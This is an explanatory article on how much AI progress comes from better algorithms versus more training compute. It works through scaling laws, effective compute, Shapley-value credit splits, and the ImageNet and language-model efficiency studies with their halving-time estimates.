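# How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more compute

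## How gains are divided between algorithms and compute

Artificial intelligence systems have improved since the early 2010s both because developers train them with far more computing power ("compute") and because they have found methods that get more out of each unit of it. Some of these methods change a model's design, such as the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which the field adopted after 2017. Others change the training procedure, and many accounts also count changes in the choice of training data. Researchers compare the two sources of progress by converting better methods into equivalent increases in compute, so a method that reaches the same result with a quarter of the compute counts as a fourfold increase.

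The division matters for forecasts and chip policy. If most gains come from ideas that work at any scale, AI could keep improving quickly on a fixed stock of hardware, and AI systems that do AI research might speed up progress further. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that if the gains depend on ever larger training runs, shortages of energy or chips, or legal limits on them, would slow algorithmic progress too.

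### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the token that really follows, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly

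C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 in 2023. Such figures normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more when the experiments are included.

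This research usually measures performance by the loss, a model's average prediction error. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better, but no model can reach a perfect score of zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss to the resources spent. The one that most later work builds on comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with their Chinchilla model:

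L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part that no amount of training removes. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the model above, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or about 2.58. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to about 2.13. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token then rises from about 8% to 12%.

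The formula can also be used to calculate the compute needed to reach a given loss L. Gundlach and colleagues put this at about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP, if a developer always splits compute between parameters and data in the best proportion. Halving the distance between the loss and its floor of 1.69 therefore takes about 90 times as much compute. Researchers count progress in multiples of compute because a small drop in loss can be equivalent to a very large saving in compute.

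Scaling laws are useful here because they predict the results of new training runs fairly well. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registered a loss prediction before training a model with 129 billion parameters. The actual loss was within 1% of the prediction.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method over an old one as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of the old method with compute C. If f(10²⁴) = 4, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to match the old method at 10²⁴ FLOP. Most published estimates are a single multiplier, the value of f at one level of compute.

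Researchers can estimate the multiplier without training the expensive old-style model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using newer methods, with 3 × 10²⁵. The scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model's performance. The multiplier is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or a little over 3. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the old curve, which the company has extrapolated beyond any model it trained with the 2025 methods. If the old methods level off before reaching the new performance, no amount of compute would be enough and the multiplier is undefined.

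The gain is measured in operations, which is not the same as time or money. Hall gives Marin's newer recipe a theoretical gain of 6.7 over the project's older one. The newer recipe is a mixture of experts, a design that passes each token through only a fraction of the model's parameters. In practice, the team obtained a speedup of 3.6 on the chips it used.

### Effective compute and the division on a log scale

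Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. It is the amount of compute the reference method would have needed to reach the same performance.

Suppose that over some period developers increase training compute 10 times, and that they also adopt a method that needs 4 times less compute for the same loss. Effective compute grows 10 × 4 = 40 times. To divide this between the two causes, researchers take logarithms, since the factors multiply and their logarithms add:

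log 40 = log 10 + log 4, or in base 10, 1.60 = 1.00 + 0.60

Compute gets 1.00/1.60, about 62%, and the method gets 0.60/1.60, about 38%. The shares are the same whatever the base of the logarithm. In doublings, for example, compute supplies 3.3 of the 5.3 and the method supplies 2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used this kind of calculation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and credited compute with slightly under two-thirds of the growth from 2014 to 2023. Other ways of dividing a joint result may give different shares.

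### The assumption of a constant shift

The worked example has an unstated assumption that the new method needs 4 times less compute whatever the size of the training run, or f(C) = 4 for every C. On a graph with loss on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the new method's curve is then the old curve shifted left by a fixed distance, so the horizontal gap between them is the same wherever it is measured.

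In a simple scaling law of the form L = E + aC^(−b), a new method produces a constant shift if it lowers a and leaves the exponent b unchanged. If it changes b, the gain depends on the amount of compute. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a method that is equivalent to 1.1 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as much at 10²⁵. If compute also grows 10 times, as in the example above, the method's share of the credit is 4% using the first figure and 38% using the second.

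Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume a constant shift, because it lets researchers summarise a decade with one rate. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, each year of progress multiplies a model's "effective" parameters and "effective" data by fixed factors at every scale. Their preferred version, with fixed exponents, was the best at predicting models held out of the fit, explaining about 91% of the variation. But versions whose exponents could change over time typically explained between 88% and 91%. The constant shift is therefore a convenient assumption that the published evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

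### How fast training compute has grown

The data on compute are comparatively good. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The compute of frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, grew 5.3 times a year over the same period, though growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. One possible reason, of which Epoch was not confident, is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. Epoch recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the summary figure.

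The newest figure is at the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, and lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. As a rough check, training compute increased about 1,700 times between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.3 times a year.

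Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and less of it to better hardware. Developers have also trained models for longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Growth from longer runs may end soon, because there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and frontier runs are on course to reach that length around 2027. Chip supply is a harder limit. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Training runs that grow by a factor of 5 a year use a larger share of that supply every year, which cannot continue indefinitely.

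These rates describe the largest training runs, and a leading model isn't necessarily one of them. In a December post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the figure for Grok 4. Anthropic's figure includes post-training, the training that follows a model's initial pass over a large body of text. backslashN took the statement as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

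### Experimental and observational estimates

Researchers can count training compute, at least roughly, but they have to infer the gain from better methods, which they do in two ways.

In experimental work, researchers train models with the old and the new method and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. Because they hold everything else fixed, the comparison is direct evidence about cause. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, varied one component at a time, and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The original way of encoding word order needed 1.44 times as much compute as a newer one, and the original activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) needed 1.17 times as much as a newer one.

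One weakness of this approach is that gains measured separately may not multiply. When the same team reverted four components together, the combined gain was 1.33 times, but the separate measurements implied 3.55. The team's explanation is that swapping single parts exaggerates their contributions because old and new parts may not fit together, just as a Model T engine may do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Each method also needs its own tuning, and a poorly tuned old method makes the new one look better than it is. The biggest problem is that large experiments are expensive. The largest Transformer in the team's scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so any conclusion about frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

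Observational studies use models that already exist. Ho and colleagues collected the size, training data, publication date and test results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which loss can also fall with publication date. They counted any improvement not explained by model size or the amount of data as algorithmic progress. This approach covers much larger models than most experimenters can afford to train, and it measures the combined effect of all innovations, including those nobody has isolated.

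This approach holds nothing fixed, and compute and methods advanced together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. The fit also cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. The model treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled, an assumption that Epoch AI's review calls clearly false. The review also gathered the observational estimates for pre-training, the initial pass over a large body of text. Taken together, their error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

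## Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

Early attempts to measure algorithmic progress in neural networks concentrated on image recognition, where researchers had used the same test, ImageNet, for years. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of unseen images for which its first guess is correct, and its top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its five best guesses is correct. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published AlexNet, whose ImageNet results set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Two later studies used AlexNet as their reference algorithm. One, based on new training runs, estimated that compute requirements halved every 16 months. The other, based on published results, estimated that they halved every nine months.

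### Training newer models to AlexNet's accuracy

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute later models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They first trained an open-source copy of AlexNet for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through all the training images). Its top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, became the threshold. They then trained 14 newer open-source models and recorded the epoch at which each one reached the threshold. For one further model, EfficientNet, they got the number of epochs from its developers.

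The compute for each model follows from a simple product:

training compute = 3 × operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

The factor of 3 covers both prediction and correction, like the 6 in C ≈ 6ND. For AlexNet, the product is 3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90, or 2.66 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For EfficientNet, it is 3 × 0.39 billion × 1.28 million × 4, or 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. AlexNet's total is 44 times EfficientNet's. The table lists the models that held the record for lowest compute at some point.

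| Model | Year | Epochs to threshold | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

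The gains came from reducing both the number of training epochs and the number of operations per image. GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but trained in one-eleventh as many epochs. The ShuffleNets saved mainly on operations per image.

A 44-fold fall in compute requirements is about 5.5 halvings. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public repository for the project, dates AlexNet to June 2012 and EfficientNet to May 2019, 84 months apart. Dividing 84 by 5.5 gives a halving about every 15 months, and a line fitted through all six records gives just under 16, the figure Hernandez and Brown published. Compute requirements therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

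The trend describes the best model at each date, and many newer models did poorly on this measure. VGG-11, a 2014 design, had a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach the threshold. ResNet-50, one of the most widely used image models of the decade, needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet.

Small choices in the procedure also affected the result. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30 times instead of 44, though the halving time would have lengthened only to about 17 months. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The usual schedule cuts this rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many models crossed the threshold at exactly epoch 31. When Hernandez and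 Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency of the newer models often rose by 2 to 4 times, with little change in final accuracy.

They also checked a harder target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. A larger EfficientNet reached it with 10 times less compute, which they converted to a halving of the compute needed every 17 months, close to the main result. This check is less solid than the main one because OpenAI's repository lists the gain as 10, but its compute figures for the two models, 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, differ by a factor of 23. In other fields they found faster progress over shorter periods. On English-to-French translation, for example, the Transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

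### Hardware, spending and the first estimate of effective compute

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the announcement of the study, compared the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, taken as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years. That rate gives an 11-fold gain over seven years, so better methods had cut the cost of training an AlexNet-level model more than better chips had. The comparison leaves out the growth in spending.

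Hernandez and Brown also made a separate calculation that included spending, which they warned was more speculative. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000 times between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying that by the 25-times efficiency gain up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-times increase in effective compute. On a log scale, the efficiency gain accounts for only about 20% of that growth. The calculation applies a gain measured on small image models to the largest runs of 2018, which included game-playing and language systems. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for those systems.

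Hernandez and Brown had several reasons to expect an underestimate. Developers had tuned the newer models for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and the open-source AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original. The biggest omission was the advance made by AlexNet itself, since systems from before 2012 might have needed vastly more compute to match it. However, the study also makes progress look as if it took less compute than it did, because it counts only the final training run and leaves out the automated search over many candidate designs that EfficientNet's designers had used. Hernandez and Brown suggested fitting scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for runs that would be too expensive to carry out, which is close to what the next study did.

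### A formula for a hundred published results

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) gathered published ImageNet results for about a hundred models instead of training their own. They estimated each model's training compute from its design and number of epochs, or from its hardware and training time. They took at most three models from each paper and left out re-implementations, whose reported performance they found unreliable. They also left out designs found by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

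Their formula treats top-1 accuracy P as the product of two parts, one limited by compute and one by data:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's, estimated at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and dataset size in multiples of AlexNet's 1.28 million images. The full model adds random noise. When accuracy is high, the error is roughly the sum of a compute term and a data term, as in the Chinchilla scaling law, except that both terms also shrink with each calendar year. This yearly shrinkage is the study's measure of algorithmic progress.

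For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are all zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or about 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%. The formula predicts 81% for a model trained with AlexNet's compute and images but 2022 methods.

The rate of progress comes from comparing two coefficients. A year of better methods adds 0.159 to C. To add as much through compute alone, ln(compute) has to rise by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which means 2.8 times as much compute. Effective compute therefore doubles about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and found an average doubling time of 8.95 months, the source of their headline figure of nine. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's measurement of 16 months lies well inside that interval, so the two results are compatible. As an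 annual gain, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is a factor of 2.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.

The formula assumes the constant shift, since the coefficient on compute is the same in every year. It also assumes that compute and methods can substitute for each other, and that methods improve at a steady pace. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a steady pace because they had too few models from the early years to estimate anything more detailed, and they warned against reading it as a finding.

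### Sharing the credit with the Shapley value

The formula can also be used to divide credit for the progress, but the contributions of compute and better methods do not simply add up. Extra compute raises accuracy more when methods are poor than when they are good, so compute's share depends on whether it is added before or after the better methods. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, handles this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order.

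Take a hypothetical newer model that uses the methods of 2017 and 100 times AlexNet's compute, with the same training images. The formula gives four predictions:

| Methods | Compute | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's | 60.7% |
| 2017 | AlexNet's | 73.2% |
| 2012 | 100 times AlexNet's | 71.2% |
| 2017 | 100 times AlexNet's | 79.5% |

The total improvement is 18.8 percentage points. If the methods change first, they contribute 12.5 points (60.7 to 73.2) and compute then adds 6.3. If compute changes first, it contributes 10.5 points (60.7 to 71.2) and the methods then add 8.3. Averaging the two orders gives 10.4 points for methods and 8.4 for compute, or 55% and 45% of the total.

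Dividing the progress on a log scale gives nearly the same answer here. Five years of better methods had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of about 175, while actual compute grew by a factor of 100, so methods account for 53% of the progress on this measure.

Three causes can be changed one at a time in six different orders, and each cause's share is its average contribution across those orders. If the newer model also had ten times as many training images, accuracy would rise to 80.9%, and the shares would be 51% for methods, 42% for compute and 7% for data. Averaging is attractive mainly because the shares always add up to the total gain and it treats all causes alike. But the causes did not change one at a time historically, so the shares depend on the rule for splitting credit as well as on the measurements.

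Erdil and Besiroglu applied the rule to pairs of well-known models. Some of their results were:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

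In the first two rows, both models used the same number of images, so data's share is zero. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, rounds the overall result to 45% for algorithms, 45% for compute and 10% for data. Those shares fit the long comparisons that start from AlexNet, but in comparisons that start from the stronger models of the mid-2010s, the share for algorithms is 25% to 35% and the share for data is 21% to 28%.

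The formula holds the yearly gain from algorithms constant, so their share of progress can fall only because developers increased compute and data faster. The falling share therefore does not show that researchers were running out of ideas. When Erdil and Besiroglu replaced accuracy with its log-odds, a scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%, the shares changed by less than three percentage points.

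Better algorithms can also reduce the need for data instead of compute, and the study estimates the two effects separately. Savings in compute accounted for at least three-quarters of the algorithmic progress. The yearly savings in data were too small to distinguish from zero.

### How the choice of accuracy threshold changes the pace

Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the results of their predecessors' method depend heavily on the accuracy threshold chosen. An old model can reach a low threshold with a modest amount of extra compute, so newer methods seem to save little compute. But it may need almost unlimited compute to reach a threshold near the current record, which makes nearly all the progress seem to come from algorithms.

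The estimated compute needed to reach a given top-1 accuracy halved every 7.7 months for 60%, every 7.5 months for 70%, every 6.7 months for 80%, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. The pace at 88% was more than ten times the pace at 60%.

In their formula, σ(D) is 0.86 for the methods of 2012 and ImageNet's own training images, so accuracy can never pass 86% however much compute a developer adds. Reaching 84% would take about 450 million times AlexNet's compute with the methods of 2012, and about 56 times with those of 2022. That is a ratio of roughly 8 million, which means the compute required halved 23 times in ten years, or about once every five months. The 2012 methods can't reach 88% with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain at that accuracy is undefined.

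Almost all of the tenfold variation in halving time lies between the last two thresholds. From 60% to 84% accuracy, the halving time shortens by less than a third. The variation also depends on an uncertain coefficient, the yearly gain on the data side (0.019 in the formula), which raises the 86% ceiling slightly each year. The coefficient's confidence interval, from −0.036 to 0.089, includes zero, and if it were zero, the halving time would be the same at every accuracy the old methods could reach. The general objection holds, because any old method that levels off will produce the same problem, but how strongly it affects ImageNet is much less certain.

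The accuracy threshold does not explain the gap between the 16-month and nine-month estimates either. Erdil and Besiroglu gave AlexNet's low accuracy as one reason the earlier study found slower progress, yet their own estimate for a 60% threshold, slightly below AlexNet's level, is 7.7 months. Their second reason was that re-implemented old models benefit from faster software libraries, but Hernandez and Brown counted operations, which a faster library does not change. The better starting values in the modern copy of AlexNet and the lack of tuning for low accuracy in its successors are more likely explanations. Chance could also account for the whole difference, since the interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

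### Doubts about the data and about ImageNet

A hundred models is a small sample for estimating a formula with this many unknowns. Erdil and Besiroglu found that quite different sets of coefficients fitted their data almost equally well, and they had to add prior assumptions about the coefficients to keep the estimates for data from taking unrealistic values.

The estimates for data are the weakest part of the study. More than half of the models trained on the same images, so comparing them can't show what more data would do. Most of the others trained first on a larger and more varied collection and then on ImageNet. Adding more images similar to ImageNet's might have had a different effect. The authors tried to adjust for this, but doing so did not improve the fit. They can separate the effects of compute and methods somewhat better, because papers from the same year used quite different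 amounts of compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu were also unsure whether progress on ImageNet is progress in recognising images. Researchers can try an idea directly on the test, see the score and adjust, so some gains may come from fitting methods to this one dataset. The paper's example is a training technique that makes models robust to deliberately altered images. It lowers ImageNet accuracy, but models trained with it do better when developers adapt them to other image tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a better test, but older models had no results on the newer ones.

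Later evidence eases this worry for network designs. In *ImageNot* (2024), researchers trained the main designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on a dataset chosen to be very different from ImageNet. The designs ranked in the same order, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion as on ImageNet. This is evidence that the gains are real, but the experiment compared accuracies, so it doesn't confirm that they are worth any particular multiple of compute. It also tested only designs, while the 2022 estimate includes improvements in training procedure.

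Readers of the vision study also argued over whether such gains could have happened without the growing amount of compute that researchers used for experiments. Neither study counts that compute.

### Later evidence from vision

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still uses the nine-month figure, as one of four estimates of efficiency progress in a model of whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The figure gets one-sixth of the weight, and an estimate based on the falling price of running language models gets half. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about the pace of efficiency progress contributed more to uncertainty about the outcome than all the other inputs combined.

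More recent vision studies are narrower. In one line of work, researchers compete to reach 94% accuracy in the shortest time on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports the record, set on one Nvidia A100 chip. The previous record, from 2023, was 6.3 seconds, and a method from 2019 takes the equivalent of about 10.4 seconds. The time therefore fell 3.2-fold in about five years, halving every three years, which is far slower than either ImageNet estimate. The comparison is loose because the CIFAR-10 results measure seconds on a chip, while the ImageNet estimates count operations. The 2019 method also came out of a speed contest, whereas nobody had designed AlexNet to reach its accuracy with little compute.

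The measured gain from a new network design depends heavily on which older design it is compared with. Most image models of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer design to images, and reported that it needed 2 to 4 times less compute than ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, for the same performance. Smith, Brock and colleagues later trained NFNets, a more modern convolutional family, on about 4 billion labelled images (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023). With comparable compute, these networks matched the published results of Vision Transformers on ImageNet, and the best reached a top-1 accuracy of 90.4%. The gain over ResNets was real, but improved convolutional networks could close the gap, so an estimate that credits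 the whole factor of 2 to 4 to the switch to Transformers would be too high.

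## Language models, 2012 to 2023: the eight-month estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu later joined Ho and others in a larger team that applied the same approach to language models. Using 231 models, the team estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell roughly threefold each year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

### The models and the tests

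The team found about 410 models with suitable test results in 226 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had all the data the formula requires. They used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate. They also left out some kinds of models they expected to scale differently, such as those that look up text in a database or learn from a larger model's output.

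The results come from three standard text collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers report a model's perplexity on these collections. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

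These results are not fully comparable. Some developers split text into whole words and others into parts of words, and switching to parts of words lowered perplexity by about 30% in one early model. In another experiment, replacing some of the training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters with an equal amount of Wikipedia and other high-quality text lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so each of these changes had a larger effect than three years of such progress. They expect most such differences to act as noise, but acknowledge that the move to parts of words may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models.

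### A scaling law that improves each year

The formula starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and lets both error terms shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

N and D are as before, except that D leaves out repeat passes through the same text, and t is the publication date in years after a reference date. The coefficients a and b measure how fast better methods shrink each term. Each year of progress multiplies effective parameters by e^(a/α) and effective data by e^(b/β). Of the coefficients, only A and B differ between the three tests. The preferred version leaves out the floor E, because the data were too poor to estimate it.

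Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

g = a/α + b/β

halving time = ln 2 / g

In the NeurIPS version of the study, the fitted values are α = 0.083, a = −0.001, β = 0.030 and b = 0.038. The parameter side contributes −0.001/0.083, or about −0.01, and the data side contributes 0.038/0.030, or about 1.27. Their sum is g ≈ 1.25, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and the compute requirement halves every 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the models and report a median halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months.

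The result depends heavily on β, which the fit estimates only roughly, with a 90% interval of 0.020 to 0.050. With b held at 0.038, the ends of that interval would give halving times of 4.4 and 11 months.

The study's split of progress between data and parameters is unreliable. Taken literally, the coefficients mean that all the progress came from better data or better use of it, and none from better use of parameters. But across resamples, higher values of a tend to come with lower values of b, so their combined effect is steadier than either coefficient alone. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, wrote in Epoch AI's 2026 review that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

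### Choosing among 90 versions

The preferred formula is one of 15 that the team compared. Some gave each test its own exponents or its own rate of progress, some allowed progress only in parameters or only in data, and some let the exponents change over time. The team fitted each formula with a penalty on large coefficients, set at six different strengths, giving 90 versions.

The team compared versions of the formula by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the formula to every model except one, predicts the missing model's loss, and repeats this for each model. The best version had an average squared error of 0.042. The team chose a simpler one, with an error of about 0.048, because it gives a single rate of progress for all three tests. A version with no progress over time had an error of about 0.064, so including the date improves the predictions, though not dramatically. A version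 in which progress changes only the exponents did about as badly as the one with no progress.

The team then combined the halving times from the different formulas, using the best penalty for each. The median was 7.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. The published figure of "approximately every 8 months" is closer to this combined estimate than to the 6.1 months from the preferred formula.

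The estimate also depended on how the team counted training data. Counting every token a model saw during training, including repeats, shortened the median to 3.0 months. When the team also assumed a single pass through the data wherever a paper did not report the number of passes, the median fell to 1.7 months and the interval included zero progress. The team had good reasons to prefer other definitions, since some older models trained on the same text hundreds of times and gained little from most of the repeats.

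A more direct check gave a slower rate of progress. The team looked for later models that matched the performance of Megatron-LM, a large 2019 model from Nvidia, with less compute. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later Transformer, it halved every 16.6 months. Both figures are within the combined interval, but each comes from only a handful of models. In the March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues ran the same check for GPT-2's performance and found that the compute needed halved every 5.9 months.

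The data contain little evidence that progress sped up or slowed down. The team tested for a change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, one year at a time. Progress was faster after the tested date in every case, but usually only slightly. The only large difference was at the start of 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer. The team cautioned that their method could miss smaller changes.

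### The shares for compute and algorithms

A halving every 7.5 months amounts to 14.4 halvings in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, or a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million times over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of that growth and compute for 58%, using these rounded figures. Ho and colleagues describe compute's share as "slightly under two-thirds".

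The 22,000-fold gain comes from compounding an average yearly rate over nine years, and nobody has observed a gain that large. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving, and the study contains no evidence that a developer could match a huge model by applying every modern method to a tiny one.

The team also used the Shapley value, the averaging rule from the vision study, to break down the improvement from one model to another for specific pairs. Some of the results are below. The percentages do not always add up to 100, because of rounding and because the study leaves out gains in the use of parameters, which were almost always zero.

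| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 90% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Recurrent networks process text one token at a time while keeping a running summary, and the LSTM was the most successful kind before the Transformer. Gopher is a 2021 DeepMind model. The study concludes from such comparisons that compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

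The algorithms' share is much smaller here than on the log scale, partly because the two calculations treat data differently. Almost all the measured progress is in effective data. In the halving time, a doubling of effective data counts as a full doubling of compute. In the Shapley calculation, it counts only for its effect on predicted performance, which is small. In the fitted formula, doubling the data shrinks the data term by 2.1%, while doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter term by 5.6%. The Shapley shares therefore depend on the split between parameters and data, the part of the fit that Ho later called unstable. The team offered the shares only as an illustration.

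Algorithms also account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues favor the explanation that developers scaled up compute faster, especially from about 2018, while methods kept improving at much the same pace. They found a slowdown in innovation after the Transformer less convincing as an explanation, because the estimated halving time did not lengthen after 2018.

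### The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling

The team estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a factor to the formula that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The fitted reduction was 5.4%. Because loss falls very slowly with compute in this formula, achieving the same reduction through compute alone would take a large increase. The compute-equivalent gain was 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5, and 8.4 at 10²² FLOP.

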